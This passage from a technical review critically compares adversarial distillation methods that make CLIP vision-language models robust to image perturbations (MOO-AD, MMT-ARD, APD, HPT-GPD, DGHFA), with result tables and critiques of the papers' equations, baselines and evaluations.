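
Dong and colleagues argue that untargeted attacks keep finding the same weak spots around the training images, so the student learns little about the rest of the teacher's decision boundaries. Targeted attacks, which can aim for any of an ImageNet image's 999 incorrect classes, cross more of these boundaries and should therefore transfer robustness better to unfamiliar datasets.

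They tested this by distilling ViT-B/32 students with each kind. The table gives percent accuracy on ImageNet and the average over three unseen datasets (SUN397, Flowers102 and CIFAR-100). The attack is 20-step PGD at 2/255. The averages in the TeCoA and FARE rows are calculated from Dong and colleagues' results for the individual datasets.

| ViT-B/32 student | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, PGD | Three unseen, clean | Three unseen, PGD |
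|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, no large teacher | 54.43 | 27.03 | 41.46 | 19.36 |
| FARE, no large teacher | 50.94 | 24.57 | 53.16 | 22.23 |
| Distilled, untargeted adversaries | 53.42 | 29.13 | 51.14 | 16.87 |
| Distilled, targeted adversaries | 50.94 | 25.88 | 53.27 | 20.59 |
| Distilled, MOO-AD adversaries | 59.28 | 36.58 | 55.74 | 24.74 |

As predicted, targeted adversaries involved a trade-off, gaining 3.7 points of robust accuracy on the unseen datasets and losing 3.3 on ImageNet. But on the unseen datasets, the student distilled with untargeted adversaries was less robust than TeCoA, which had no large teacher, and the student distilled with targeted adversaries was still less robust than FARE. A robust ViT-L/14 teacher was not enough by itself to improve zero-shot robustness on these three datasets.

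### The two-objective attack

MOO-AD creates ten adversaries for each image and tries to spread them over many wrong classes. Dong and colleagues say that plain targeted attacks tend to get stuck inside the region of a single class, so they set up the search as a problem with two objectives. With the classes numbered from 1 to $C$ and $p_c$ as the student's probability for class $c$, these are

$$F_1(x') = \sum_{c=1}^{C} c\,p_c(x'), \qquad F_2(x') = C - F_1(x')$$

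$F_1$ is the average class number in the student's prediction. The attack tries to minimise $F_1$ and $F_2$ while keeping the cross-entropy on the true label high for both the student and the teacher. Because $F_1$ and $F_2$ always add up to $C$, lowering one raises the other, so every solution is Pareto optimal. Dong and colleagues chose this form because methods for such problems look for a varied set of solutions instead of a single best one.

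In practice they subtract the two cross-entropies from each objective, which gives $F'_1$ and $F'_2$. They then take a pair of weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that add up to 1 and minimise

$$\max\big(w_1F'_1,\;w_2F'_2\big) + 0.001\,\big(w_1F'_1+w_2F'_2\big)$$

Ignoring the cross-entropies, this is smallest where $w_1F_1 = w_2(C-F_1)$, so $F_1 = w_2C$. With 1,000 classes and $w_2 = 0.3$, the attack optimizes toward an image whose average predicted class number is 300. Ten weight pairs give ten different targets. The cross-entropies shift these targets only slightly, since they are small compared with a scale that runs to 1,000.

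The weakness is that class numbers are only labels. An average of 300 can mean that the student is certain of class 300, or that it gives 70% to class 1 and 30% to class 998. The attack treats these two predictions as the same, even though they involve different objects. Renumbering the classes would also change which adversaries count as far apart. Dong and colleagues illustrate the idea with five adversaries that the student assigns to five different classes with complete certainty, a case where the numbers do distinguish them. They also prove that two adversaries with distant objective values must differ as images, but different images can still have similar values. They report no run with the classes renumbered or with ten randomly chosen targets per image, either of which would show how much the numbering matters.

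The attack is also hard to reproduce from the paper because the published pseudocode differs from the equations in several places:

- The equations multiply each probability by its class number. The pseudocode multiplies it by the image's own label, which leaves just the probability of the true class if the label is a vector with a single 1.
- In the equations, minimising the objective raises the loss of both models. The pseudocode adds the student's loss instead of subtracting it, so minimising would lower the student's loss.
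- The equation for each step adds the sign of the gradient, which would increase the quantity that the attack is meant to decrease. The pseudocode subtracts it.
- The equations clip the image back into the allowed box after every step. The pseudocode limits only the size of each step, so several steps together could exceed 2/255.

Run as printed, the pseudocode would mostly produce images that are easier for the student, so it is very unlikely to have produced the reported results. The supplement also describes a penalty, missing from the pseudocode, for adversaries in the same batch that have nearly equal objective values. With the stated setting, the penalty falls to about 2% of its maximum once two adversaries' values differ by 0.01, so it only separates adversaries whose values are almost identical.

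### What the student learns to match

The main loss compares the student's and the teacher's predictions, both on the clean image and on each of its $n$ adversaries:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\Vert S(x)\big) + \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x'_i)\Vert S(x'_i)\big)$$

The weight $\beta$ is 4 and $n$ is 10. Raising $\beta$ made the student more robust and less accurate on clean images. The loss does not use the true labels; only the attack does.

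In the second term, the teacher also receives the perturbed image, whereas ARD and RSLAD train the student to match the teacher's output on the clean image. Dong and colleagues argue that requiring the clean output everywhere in the perturbation box over-corrects the student and makes its predictions too smooth to generalise. But in Goldblum and colleagues' CIFAR experiments, using the teacher's output on the perturbed image as the target lowered both clean and robust accuracy. MOO-AD carries an extra risk because its attack also tries to fool the teacher. When the attack succeeds, the student learns to copy a wrong, or at least doubtful, output. The MOO-AD ablations do not include a version that uses the teacher's clean outputs as targets, so they do not settle this disagreement.

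A further term compares the ten teacher predictions with the ten student predictions as groups. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two sets of points are. With a similarity function $k$, teacher predictions $z$ and student predictions $w$, it is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,[k(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}\,[k(w,w')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,[k(z,w)]$$

The first two parts measure how similar the predictions are within each group, and the last part measures how similar they are across the groups. If the two groups have the same distribution, the result is zero. A student that gave all the right predictions but for the wrong adversaries would still score zero on this group term, while the KL loss would penalise it. A student that matched every prediction exactly would score zero on both, so the group term only changes which errors count most while the match is imperfect.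 The group term has a weight of 2.5 in the total loss.

Dong and colleagues also argue theoretically that training on these adversaries lowers an upper bound on the student's robust error. The argument requires $\kappa$ to be at least as large as the student's error on clean images, where $\kappa$ is how much more vulnerable correctly classified adversaries are than clean images to a further small perturbation. This condition failed in the sixth of the ten epochs, when $\kappa$ was 0.391 and the clean error was 0.413, although they write that it holds throughout training. It held by 0.003 in the seventh epoch and by 0.024 in the tenth. Their supporting table doesn't cover the first five epochs. The argument would also apply to other adversaries that meet the condition, so it gives no particular reason to prefer this attack.

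### Results for MOO-AD

The table shows ViT-B/32 accuracy in percent, averaged over all 15 datasets. The students were trained at 2/255, so the last two columns test them against stronger attacks than those used in training.

| Model | Clean | PGD, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 3/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 48.83 | 27.33 | 25.75 | 17.08 | 10.35 |
| PMG-AFT | 49.71 | 28.44 | 26.98 | 18.22 | 11.17 |
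| FARE | 56.68 | 30.94 | 29.30 | 18.47 | 11.52 |
| MOO-AD | 58.96 | 35.70 | 34.16 | 24.29 | 16.64 |

The ViT-L/14 teacher reaches 70.95% on clean images and 54.19% under PGD, so MOO-AD closes a little under a third of the gap in robust accuracy between a TeCoA student and the teacher. Under AutoAttack, its lead over FARE stays at around five points as the radius grows, although every method's accuracy falls. Under PGD, MOO-AD scored 25.16% at 3/255 and 18.47% at 4/255, while FARE scored 19.31% and 12.42%. At 4/255, MOO-AD therefore classifies almost 50% more images correctly than FARE.

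PCAM distorts the average here, as it did in the earlier comparison of FARE with TeCoA. On PCAM, MOO-AD scores 49.81% on clean images and 45.28% under PGD, while FARE scores 23.36% under PGD. The teacher scores 51.04% and 50.31%, and again seems to give nearly every image the same answer. Without PCAM, MOO-AD's lead over FARE under PGD shrinks from 4.8 points to 3.5. Another part of the lead comes from ImageNet, which the student trained on and where it is 12 points ahead of FARE. On the remaining 13 datasets, which measure zero-shot robustness, MOO-AD averages 34.9% under PGD and FARE 32.0%. Their clean averages on these datasets are 59.6% and 58.0%. MOO-AD is still more robust than FARE, but by 2.9 points rather than the headline 4.8.

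The gains are smaller again with ResNet students. The ResNet-50 student reaches 47.29% clean accuracy, 26.33% under PGD and 24.58% under AutoAttack, while PMG-AFT, the most robust fine-tuning method on this network, reaches 45.11%, 24.68% and 23.05%. The ResNet-101 student reaches 49.82%, 29.91% and 28.30%, against 46.28%, 27.96% and 26.29% for PMG-AFT. A lead of 1.5 to 2 points under attack may not justify storing, running and attacking a ViT-L/14 during training.

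Dong and colleagues also tested MOO-AD with visual prompt tuning in place of full fine-tuning. It reached 18.75% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 16.47% for the best fine-tuning method. Under Co-Attack, one of the attacks they ran on captions and images together, MOO-AD kept 30.24% accuracy and PMG-AFT 28.11%. They credit this advantage to more robust image vectors, since MOO-AD trains only the image encoder.

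They applied MOO-AD to a CLIP model for chest X-rays and measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a diseased case above a healthy one. On ChestX-ray14, AUC under attack at 1/255 was 0.561 with MOO-AD and 0.538 with the best alternative. Chance is 0.5, so neither would be of much clinical use under attack.

### Where the gain comes from

MOO-AD changes several things at once, and an ablation shows which of them account for its 8.37-point lead over TeCoA under PGD. The figures are averages over the 15 datasets.

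| Training of the ViT-B/32 student | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | PGD gain from this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, no large teacher | 48.83 | 27.33 | 25.75 | |
| Robust teacher, untargeted adversaries | 55.48 | 32.37 | 31.06 | +5.04 |
| Robust teacher, MOO-AD adversaries | 57.72 | 34.43 | 33.29 | +2.06 |
| Group matching added | 58.96 | 35.70 | 34.16 | +1.27 |

About 60% of the gain comes from distilling a robust teacher with untargeted adversaries. This step also replaces the true labels with soft targets and adds a clean-image term, so the teacher's robustness may not account for all of that improvement. Compared with FARE, which doesn't use a large teacher, this step raises accuracy under PGD by only 1.4 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points.

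This result is surprising given the figures above, where the student distilled with untargeted adversaries was 2.5 points less robust than TeCoA on the three unseen datasets and only 2.1 points more robust on ImageNet. If both sets of figures describe the same model, its gain must come from the other 11 datasets, where it would have to average at least seven points more than TeCoA. PCAM could account for part of that. The average improvement is therefore a poor guide to how distillation will affect robustness on a particular new dataset.

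The gain from MOO-AD's own adversaries depends on how many of them there are. Dong and colleagues varied the number per image, with the full method in each case:

| MOO-AD adversaries per image | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.97 | 32.17 | 30.89 | 54.8 |
| 5 | 58.23 | 34.28 | 32.74 | 78.2 |
| 10 | 58.96 | 35.70 | 34.16 | 98.9 |
| 20 | 59.31 | 35.93 | 34.38 | 140.7 |
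| 30 | 59.47 | 36.11 | 34.49 | 181.5 |

With one adversary per image, the full MOO-AD method is no more robust than distillation with ordinary adversaries (32.17% against 32.37%). Dong and colleagues do not state how many ordinary adversaries each image received in the ablation. If it was one, some of the 2.06-point gain may come from using ten adversaries rather than from how MOO-AD chooses them. The best evidence that the choice matters comes from runs that added other kinds of adversaries to MOO-AD's own. PGD accuracy fell to 33.25% with untargeted adversaries, 34.18% with targeted ones, and 34.79% with both.

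Training for ten epochs takes about 16.5 hours with ten adversaries per image and about nine hours with one. The difference is surprisingly small, since each extra adversary needs its own ten gradient steps through the student and the ViT-L/14 teacher but adds only four to six minutes to an epoch that takes 55 minutes with one adversary. Dong and colleagues do not explain this, so the times are better read as a rough guide to relative compute. At deployment, the student needs the same compute as any other ViT-B/32.

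Halving or doubling the weight on the two cross-entropies inside the attack changed PGD accuracy by less than one percentage point. Halving it raised accuracy on the three unseen datasets from 24.74% to 25.12% and lowered it on ImageNet from 36.58% to 35.93%, while doubling it had the opposite effects. These differences are small, but they fit the explanation that damaging adversarial examples help on familiar images and varied ones help on unfamiliar images.

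### Missing distillation baselines

MOO-AD's main results and supplement include no comparison with existing distillation methods, which are the obvious baselines. The baselines TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE all fine-tune a small CLIP without a larger teacher. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) lists ARD, RSLAD, AdaAD and several others as the established methods for passing robustness from a large classifier to a small one. AdaAD, which *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models* (2023) introduced, would have been an especially useful comparison because, like MOO-AD, it uses the robust teacher to construct the perturbation. It searches for the image on which student and teacher disagree most.

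The same lead author had already published two relevant methods. *Robust Distillation via Untargeted and Targeted Intermediate Adversarial Samples* (Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, 2024) combines targeted and untargeted attacks and distills using the partly perturbed images produced during them. *Improving Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fine-tuning method that it describes as the most robust to date across 15 datasets. The MOO-AD paper cites both but gives no results for either.

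The closest substitute is the student in the ablation that was trained with a robust teacher and untargeted adversaries. MOO-AD beats that student by 3.3 points under PGD and 3.1 under AutoAttack, which is a fairer estimate of its contribution than its lead over TeCoA. The teacher is the unusually strong TeCoA model noted earlier, and a student of the weaker TeCoA model that Schlarmann and colleagues trained might gain less. Dong and colleagues did not try a conventionally trained robust teacher or a FARE teacher, although FARE kept more zero-shot accuracy in the earlier comparison.

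### Adding an ordinary CLIP as a second teacher

A robust CLIP has lost some of the original's clean accuracy, and its student inherits that loss. MMT-ARD, a paper by Li and colleagues that shares two authors with MOO-AD, tries to correct this by adding a second teacher that has had no adversarial training. The robust teacher is an adversarially trained ViT-L/14, whose file name suggests that it comes from PMG-AFT, and the clean teacher is an ordinary ViT-L/14. The students are CLIP models with a ViT-B/32, a ResNet-50 or a ResNet-101, and a second ViT-B/32 trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by learning only small additions to the weights.

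The clean teacher labels the clean image $x$ and the robust teacher labels the perturbed image $x'$. With the teacher first in the KL, the loss that Li and colleagues describe is

$$w_{\text{clean}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T_{\text{clean}}(x)\Vert S(x)\big) + w_{\text{adv}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T_{\text{adv}}(x')\Vert S(x')\big)$$

As in FARE, the attack looks for the perturbation that moves the model's output furthest from its output on the clean image. (Their printed formula puts this distance, a single number, inside a KL divergence, which needs probabilities. The loss above follows their description in words.)

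The weights change from image to image. A teacher's confidence is its highest class probability, and the rule compares the two teachers' confidences:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\mathrm{conf}_{\text{adv}}(x)}{\mathrm{conf}_{\text{clean}}(x)+10^{-5}}, \qquad w_{\text{adv}}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(\rho(x)-\tau)}}, \qquad w_{\text{clean}}(x) = 1-w_{\text{adv}}(x)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $\lambda$ is 4 and $\tau$ is 0.5. If the robust teacher's confidence is 0.60 and the clean teacher's is 0.80, then $\rho$ is 0.75 and the robust teacher gets a weight of 0.73. If the robust teacher's confidence drops to 0.20, its weight falls to 0.27. Li and colleagues reason that the attack has probably affected a teacher with low confidence. But an attack can also make the robust teacher give a wrong answer with high confidence, and the rule would then give that answer more weight.

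The table compares MMT-ARD with the same student taught by the robust teacher alone. The attacked columns show percent accuracy under PGD. Li and colleagues label the last column zero-shot accuracy but do not name its datasets. They evidently measured this accuracy under attack, since it falls as the attack gets stronger.

| Student | Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 | Zero-shot, 1/255 |
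|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Robust teacher only | 61.84 | 49.00 | 34.56 | 22.72 | 13.76 | 26.40 |
| ViT-B/32 | MMT-ARD | 63.48 | 49.34 | 34.78 | 22.24 | 12.92 | 27.10 |
| ResNet-50 | Robust teacher only | 43.92 | 23.92 | 10.14 | 4.04 | 1.28 | 6.5 |
| ResNet-50 | MMT-ARD | 46.56 | 25.36 | 10.94 | 4.28 | 1.46 | 9.0 |
| ResNet-101 | Robust teacher only | 45.84 | 20.44 | 7.54 | 2.26 | 0.62 | 3.8 |
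| ResNet-101 | MMT-ARD | 49.48 | 27.30 | 12.46 | 4.78 | 1.62 | 13.0 |
| ViT-B/32, LoRA | Robust teacher only | 43.24 | 22.46 | 9.46 | 2.74 | 0.74 | 16.10 |
| ViT-B/32, LoRA | MMT-ARD | 45.76 | 23.06 | 9.24 | 2.52 | 0.62 | 17.2 |

The second teacher raises clean accuracy for every student, by 1.6 to 3.6 points. It hardly changes robustness for either ViT-B/32 student. The fully trained one gains 0.22 points at 2/255 and loses 0.84 at 4/255. Only the ResNet-101 becomes clearly more robust, gaining 6.9 points at 1/255 and 4.9 at 2/255. But with the robust teacher alone, it was less robust than the smaller ResNet-50, so that baseline may have been poorly trained.

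These numbers do not support the paper's main claims. Li and colleagues report that ViT-B/32 robust accuracy at 1/255 rose by 4.32 points, from 45.02% to 49.34%, but the baseline in their table is 49.00%, so the gain is 0.34 points. They also claim a gain of 3.5 points in zero-shot accuracy, but the table shows 0.7. They give no measured training times to support their claim that training is 2.3 times as efficient.

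Differences of a few tenths of a point are probably noise. Every clean and robust accuracy in MMT-ARD's results is a multiple of 0.02, as a single test on 5,000 images would produce. If so, the sampling error on a robust accuracy near 35% is about 0.7 points, three times the gain at 2/255. The zero-shot figures are all multiples of 0.1, which suggests 1,000 images and an even larger error. Li and colleagues state that they averaged three runs, but such averages would not normally all be such round numbers.

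Their tests with fixed weights are more informative than the main comparison. They trained the ViT-B/32 student with several ratios between the two teachers, and the results at 2/255 are easiest to read in order of the robust teacher's share:

| Robust teacher's share of the weight | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72.14 | 11.54 |
| 67% | 71.26 | 16.18 |
| 75% | 69.88 | 18.76 |
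| 80% | 68.72 | 21.84 |
| 86% | 63.88 | 34.42 |
| 88% | 63.74 | 34.44 |
| 96% | 62.88 | 34.60 |
| 100% | 61.96 | 34.56 |
| Set per image by the confidence rule | 63.48 | 34.78 |

An equal split between the clean and robust teachers lowers robust accuracy by 23 points and raises clean accuracy by 10. Robust accuracy rises by more than 12 points as the robust teacher's share goes from 80% to 86%, then stays level. A small share of clean teaching therefore seems to add about two points of clean accuracy with no measurable loss of robustness. The confidence rule performs about the same as a fixed 86% share, with 0.4 points less clean accuracy and 0.4 points more robust accuracy. A fixed weight is simpler, and these results give no reason to prefer the rule unless finding the right weight takes too much compute.

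Clean and robust teachers also conflict outside CLIP. On small image datasets such as CIFAR-10, *CIARD* (2025) adds a contrastive loss to keep the two teachers' objectives from interfering with each other, and keeps training the robust teacher on new adversarial examples so that it doesn't deteriorate. It reports average improvements of 3.53% in robustness and 5.87% in clean accuracy. MMT-ARD has no comparable mechanism and relies only on its weights.

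Li and colleagues also prove a guarantee for students of several teachers. Write $\gamma_m(x)$ for the margin of teacher $m$, which is how far its logit for the true class exceeds its best wrong logit. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between the student's logits and the teachers' weighted average, and let $L_S$ limit how fast any student logit can change as the image changes. For any perturbation of Euclidean length at most $\epsilon$, the student's margin is then at least

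$$\sum_m w_m\gamma_m(x) - 2\Delta(x) - 2L_S\,\epsilon$$

If the teachers' average margin is 3, $\Delta$ is 0.5 and $L_S$ is 2, the prediction is safe against perturbations up to length 0.5. The bound uses the teachers' margins only on the clean image, so a teacher with no robustness but equally large margins would give the same guarantee as a robust one. Only $L_S$, a property of the student, limits the effect of the perturbation. The bound therefore doesn't explain why a robust teacher helps, and it would favour the more confident clean teacher, contrary to the fixed-weight results.

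## Using a CLIP teacher that was never adversarially trained

MMT-ARD used an ordinary CLIP teacher alongside a robust one. Other methods use only an ordinary teacher, because making a large CLIP robust takes extra compute and lowers its clean accuracy. Their teacher therefore has no robustness to transfer to the student.

Most of these methods avoid the problem as ARD does, by never asking the teacher about an attacked image. The teacher labels the clean image $x$, and the student learns to give the same answer on the perturbed image $x'$:

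$$\min_S\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\Vert\,S(x')\big)\big]$$

Suppose the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.80 on a clean photograph, but would give "truck" 0.90 on the attacked version. The loss uses only the teacher's clean prediction, so the student still learns to answer "cat" on the attacked image. As in FARE, the student gets all of its robustness from training on images perturbed against it.

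The student needs perturbed images during distillation to gain robustness. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* includes a control in which a ViT-B/32 CLIP learned from an ordinary ViT-B/16 CLIP on clean images only. Its robust accuracy over 16 datasets was 11.72%, lower than the 17.38% of a ViT-B/32 with no extra training.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Goldblum and colleagues and of Zi and colleagues, adversarial training with a non-robust teacher produced a less robust student than plain adversarial training did. But CLIP students usually start from pretrained weights and have to work on datasets they never train on, so a clean teacher can help them retain what they learned in pretraining.

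### Two equal CLIP models with learned prompts

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models*, use two copies of the same CLIP model, either ViT-B/16 or ViT-L/14, as teacher and student, so the student is no smaller than the teacher. Training leaves CLIP's weights frozen and adjusts only the prompts, which are 16 extra vectors inserted at each of 12 layers in both the image and text encoders.

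In Adversarial Prompt Distillation (APD), the attack raises the student's cross-entropy on the true label. The student then minimises the KL loss above. The teacher's prompts are trained at the same time, with the loss

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(T(x),y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\Vert\,S(x')\big)$$

The first term makes the teacher accurate on the dataset. The second moves it toward predictions that the student can match. The student was most robust with $\beta$ at 0.2, and larger values steadily lowered its clean accuracy. Luo and colleagues also tried tuning the teacher on clean images before distillation and then freezing it. This beat the methods without a teacher but did worse than training the teacher and student together.

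Training used 16 images per class and two PGD steps at a radius of 1/255, and testing used 100 steps at the same radius. The table gives average accuracy in percent over 11 datasets. FAP-VL is an earlier method that also trains prompts in both encoders.

| Trained prompts | ViT-B/16, clean | ViT-B/16, PGD | ViT-L/14, clean | ViT-L/14, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, no teacher | 74.42 | 3.86 | 82.89 | 38.03 |
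| Image only, no teacher | 73.62 | 39.72 | 75.57 | 48.49 |
| Both, no teacher | 70.98 | 43.78 | 78.49 | 69.19 |
| FAP-VL | 75.34 | 45.25 | 78.66 | 69.95 |
| APD | 75.73 | 48.38 | 81.58 | 73.53 |

The third and fifth rows differ only in the teacher, which adds 4.6 points of robust accuracy and 4.8 points of clean accuracy on ViT-B/16. Much of the improvement comes from EuroSAT, where the student's clean accuracy was 36.0% without a teacher, compared with 76.9% for APD. On the other ten datasets, the teacher adds 3.4 points of robust accuracy and only 1.1 points of clean accuracy. The gain in robustness is useful, but most of the 48.38% comes from adversarially training the prompts.

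The robust accuracies are probably too high, especially for ViT-L/14. The step size in the test attack equals the radius, so each step moves a pixel from the centre of its allowed range to the edge, and the attack cannot make fine adjustments. A model with only text prompts still scored 38.03% on ViT-L/14, although text prompts leave the image encoder unchanged and Schlarmann and colleagues reduced plain ViT-L/14 to 0.0% at 2/255. Luo and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on ViT-B/16, where accuracy fell sharply for every method but APD kept an average lead of 3.42 points over FAP-VL.

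They also tuned prompts on ImageNet and attacked the models on four test sets with distribution shifts. The ViT-B/16 student scored 31.5% on ImageNet-R, 19.1% on ImageNet-Sketch, 22.7% on ImageNet-V2 and 1.4% on ImageNet-A. It averaged 18.7%, less than one point above image prompts trained without a teacher. With ViT-L/14, APD averaged 43.2% and FAP-VL averaged 40.6%.

### An ordinary CLIP that resists attacks on another CLIP

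An adversarial perturbation computed from one network's gradients is suited to that network's weights and may work less well on another. The proxy-robustness study tested this by building adversarial examples against one CLIP architecture and running them on others, using ten-step PGD at 1/255. An ordinary ViT-B/32 CLIP lost no more than 20% of its accuracy on several datasets when the examples came from other CLIP models. ViT models were more robust than ResNet ones. Even at 4/255 and 8/255, the other CLIP models kept at least 75% of their clean accuracy on examples built against ViT-B/32. The study calls this robustness to other models' adversarial examples "proxy adversarial robustness".

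Adversarial examples do transfer between conventional classifiers. Examples built against a ResNet-20 cut a ResNet-32's accuracy from 89.80% to 6.54% and a VGG-16's from 92.97% to 14.57%. The study conjectures that training image and text encoders together lets CLIP models differ more from one another, but it does not test this.

Resisting attacks transferred from another model is a much weaker form of robustness than resisting attacks on the model itself. An attack that uses the ViT-B/32's own gradients reduces its accuracy to almost zero, and anyone can compute those gradients because CLIP's weights are public. The study also used plain PGD for its transfer tests. An ordinary CLIP may be less resistant to SGA, SA-Attack and OT-Attack, which Luo and colleagues list as attacks designed to transfer between vision-language models.

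The method built on this observation, HPT-GPD, takes an ordinary ViT-B/16 CLIP as a frozen teacher and trains a ViT-B/32 student in two stages:

- In the warm-up, the student on $x'$ learns to match the teacher on the clean image $x$, at a very low learning rate. A running average of the student's weights over these epochs becomes an anchor.
- In the main stage, the learning rate is a thousand times higher, and the student on $x'$ learns to match the teacher on the same perturbed image, which gives the loss $\mathrm{KL}(T(x')\Vert S(x'))$. At the start of each epoch, the training averages the student's current weights equally with the anchor's.

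In the main stage, unlike in the usual setup, the teacher labels the attacked image $x'$. With most classifiers this would be risky, because a perturbation that fools the student often fools the teacher too. Here the attack targets the ViT-B/32 student, so the ViT-B/16 teacher still classifies most of the images correctly, and its labels on $x'$ stay close to its labels on $x$. This proxy robustness makes the teacher's labels usable, but the student still becomes robust by training on its own adversarial examples.

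The student trained for ten epochs on TinyImageNet with two-step PGD at 1/255. The table gives the study's accuracies in percent, averaged over 16 datasets including TinyImageNet. The last column uses the two PGD variants from AutoAttack.

| ViT-B/32 model | Clean | Ten-step PGD | Two AutoAttack attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 59.88 | 17.38 | 1.74 |
| TeCoA | 46.99 | 26.96 | not reported |
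| PMG-AFT | 55.18 | 29.95 | 5.58 |
| HPT-GPD | 57.75 | 35.16 | 11.43 |

HPT-GPD looks clearly better than PMG-AFT under PGD, but it loses two-thirds of its robust accuracy under the stronger attacks. Ten-step PGD is a poor test in this setting. On PCAM, HPT-GPD's accuracy was 58.14% on clean images and 58.15% under PGD, but the AutoAttack pair cut it to 0.87%.

The comparison with PMG-AFT is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues reported 17.91% for PMG-AFT under AutoAttack, with the same student architecture, fine-tuning set and radius. That is about three times the 5.58% in this table and well above HPT-GPD's 11.43%. Both papers report 1.74% for plain CLIP, so a difference in the attack seems unlikely to explain the gap. Unless the PMG-AFT model in the new study trained badly, HPT-GPD may be less robust than the method it is claimed to improve on.

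The study includes an "adaptive attack" that uses gradients from both the student and the teacher, and it reports 42.48% accuracy under this attack as evidence of robustness. PGD on the student alone lowered accuracy further, to 35.16%. Adding the teacher's gradients made the attack weaker, probably because they pull the perturbation away from the student's weak spots. The teacher plays no part once the student is in use, so attacks on the student alone are the harder tests.

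The study also trained and tested models at larger radii, using the same radius for both. Under ten-step PGD, robust accuracy was 17.76% at 4/255 and 5.73% at 8/255, compared with 7.89% and 1.35% for TeCoA. The study did not run AutoAttack at these radii.

The warm-up mainly protects clean accuracy. With the main stage's loss alone, the student reached 38.06% accuracy under PGD and 52.31% on clean images. Adding the warm-up lowered PGD accuracy by 2.9 points and raised clean accuracy by 5.4. An epoch took 1,486 seconds, compared with 1,817 for PMG-AFT and 1,112 for TeCoA.

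To explain why the warm-up works, the study gives an upper bound on the student's combined error on clean and perturbed images. The proof assumes that the loss obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the loss between two predictions is never larger than the sum of the losses through a third. The study claims that cross-entropy and KL divergence obey it, but neither does. For example, with the two-class predictions (0.5, 0.5), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.99, 0.01), the KL divergence from the first to the third is about 1.61, while the two steps through the second add up to only 0.66. The proof therefore does not establish the bound for the losses that the method uses.

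The student is barely smaller than the teacher, because ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 have the same number of layers and the same width, and so nearly the same number of weights. ViT-B/32 runs faster because it cuts a 224-pixel image into 49 patches instead of 196. The study also tried a ResNet-50 student with a ViT-B/32 teacher, and reports that this pairing beat TeCoA on most datasets.

### A smaller student for medical images

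*DGHFA*, presented by Xiao, Wu and colleagues at the MICCAI medical-imaging conference in 2025, substantially compresses one of its teachers. That teacher is Conch, a CLIP-style model for pathology slides whose ViT-B/16 image encoder has about 86 million parameters. The student is a ResNet-18 with about 11 million. For chest X-rays, the teacher is CXR-CLIP, whose image encoder the paper describes as a ViT-Tiny. A standard ViT-Tiny has fewer parameters than a ResNet-18, so the X-ray student may be larger than its teacher. In both cases, the student keeps the teacher's text encoder.

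The training loss has five parts:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(S(x),y\big)+\mathrm{CE}\big(S(x'),y\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\Vert S(x)\big)+L_{\text{grad}}+L_{\text{feat}}$$

Here the teacher's probabilities guide the student only on the clean image. On the perturbed image, the student learns from the true label and from $L_{\text{feat}}$, which does not involve the teacher. The attack produces a series of increasingly perturbed images, and $L_{\text{feat}}$ pulls the student's vector for each of them toward its own vector for the clean image. The stronger perturbations count for more as training proceeds.

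$L_{\text{grad}}$ is the more unusual part. Earlier work had linked robustness to gradients that highlight features a person would notice, such as edges and textures. Xiao and colleagues reason that a pretrained medical model already has such gradients, so they train the student to imitate them. They give more weight to images on which the teacher is unsure and, in principle, to classes on which the student is weak.

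The equations for this part do not work as printed. They subtract the teacher's gradient with respect to its weights from the student's gradient with respect to its own weights, which is impossible because a ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-18 have different numbers of weights. Gradients with respect to the image would have the same shape and fit the reasoning about edges and textures, so the code probably uses those. The rule for class weights also has the opposite sign from the description, so it would lower the weights of the classes with the highest loss.

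The table gives percent accuracy on CRC100K (pathology images in nine classes) and RSNA (X-rays in two classes) at a radius of 8/255. AdaAD is the best existing method in the comparison.

| Model | CRC100K, clean | CRC100K, AutoAttack | RSNA, clean | RSNA, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no teacher | 92.7 | 44.5 | 78.2 | 29.5 |
| AdaAD | 93.2 | 84.5 | 83.2 | 66.9 |
| DGHFA | 95.8 | 86.3 | 85.4 | 68.4 |
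| Teacher, zero-shot | 79.8 | 50.6 | 80.2 | 40.3 |
| Teacher, fine-tuned | 97.3 | 63.6 | 89.5 | 54.5 |

The student performs about as well as the fine-tuned teacher on clean pathology images and much better under attack. It beats AdaAD by 1.8 and 1.5 points under AutoAttack, and by 2.3 and 1.7 points on average across the paper's four attacks.

The first row casts doubt on all the robust accuracies. A network with ordinary training normally has almost no accuracy left at 8/255, as Goldblum and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 even with plain PGD. The 44.5% under AutoAttack therefore suggests that the attacks in this study did not work properly, as does the zero-shot teacher's 50.6%. The ranking of the methods might hold under a better test, but a lead of under two points is too small to rely on. Much of the effect also comes from the plain cross-entropy terms, so the results do not isolate what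 the clean teacher contributes.

### Clean and robust teachers compared

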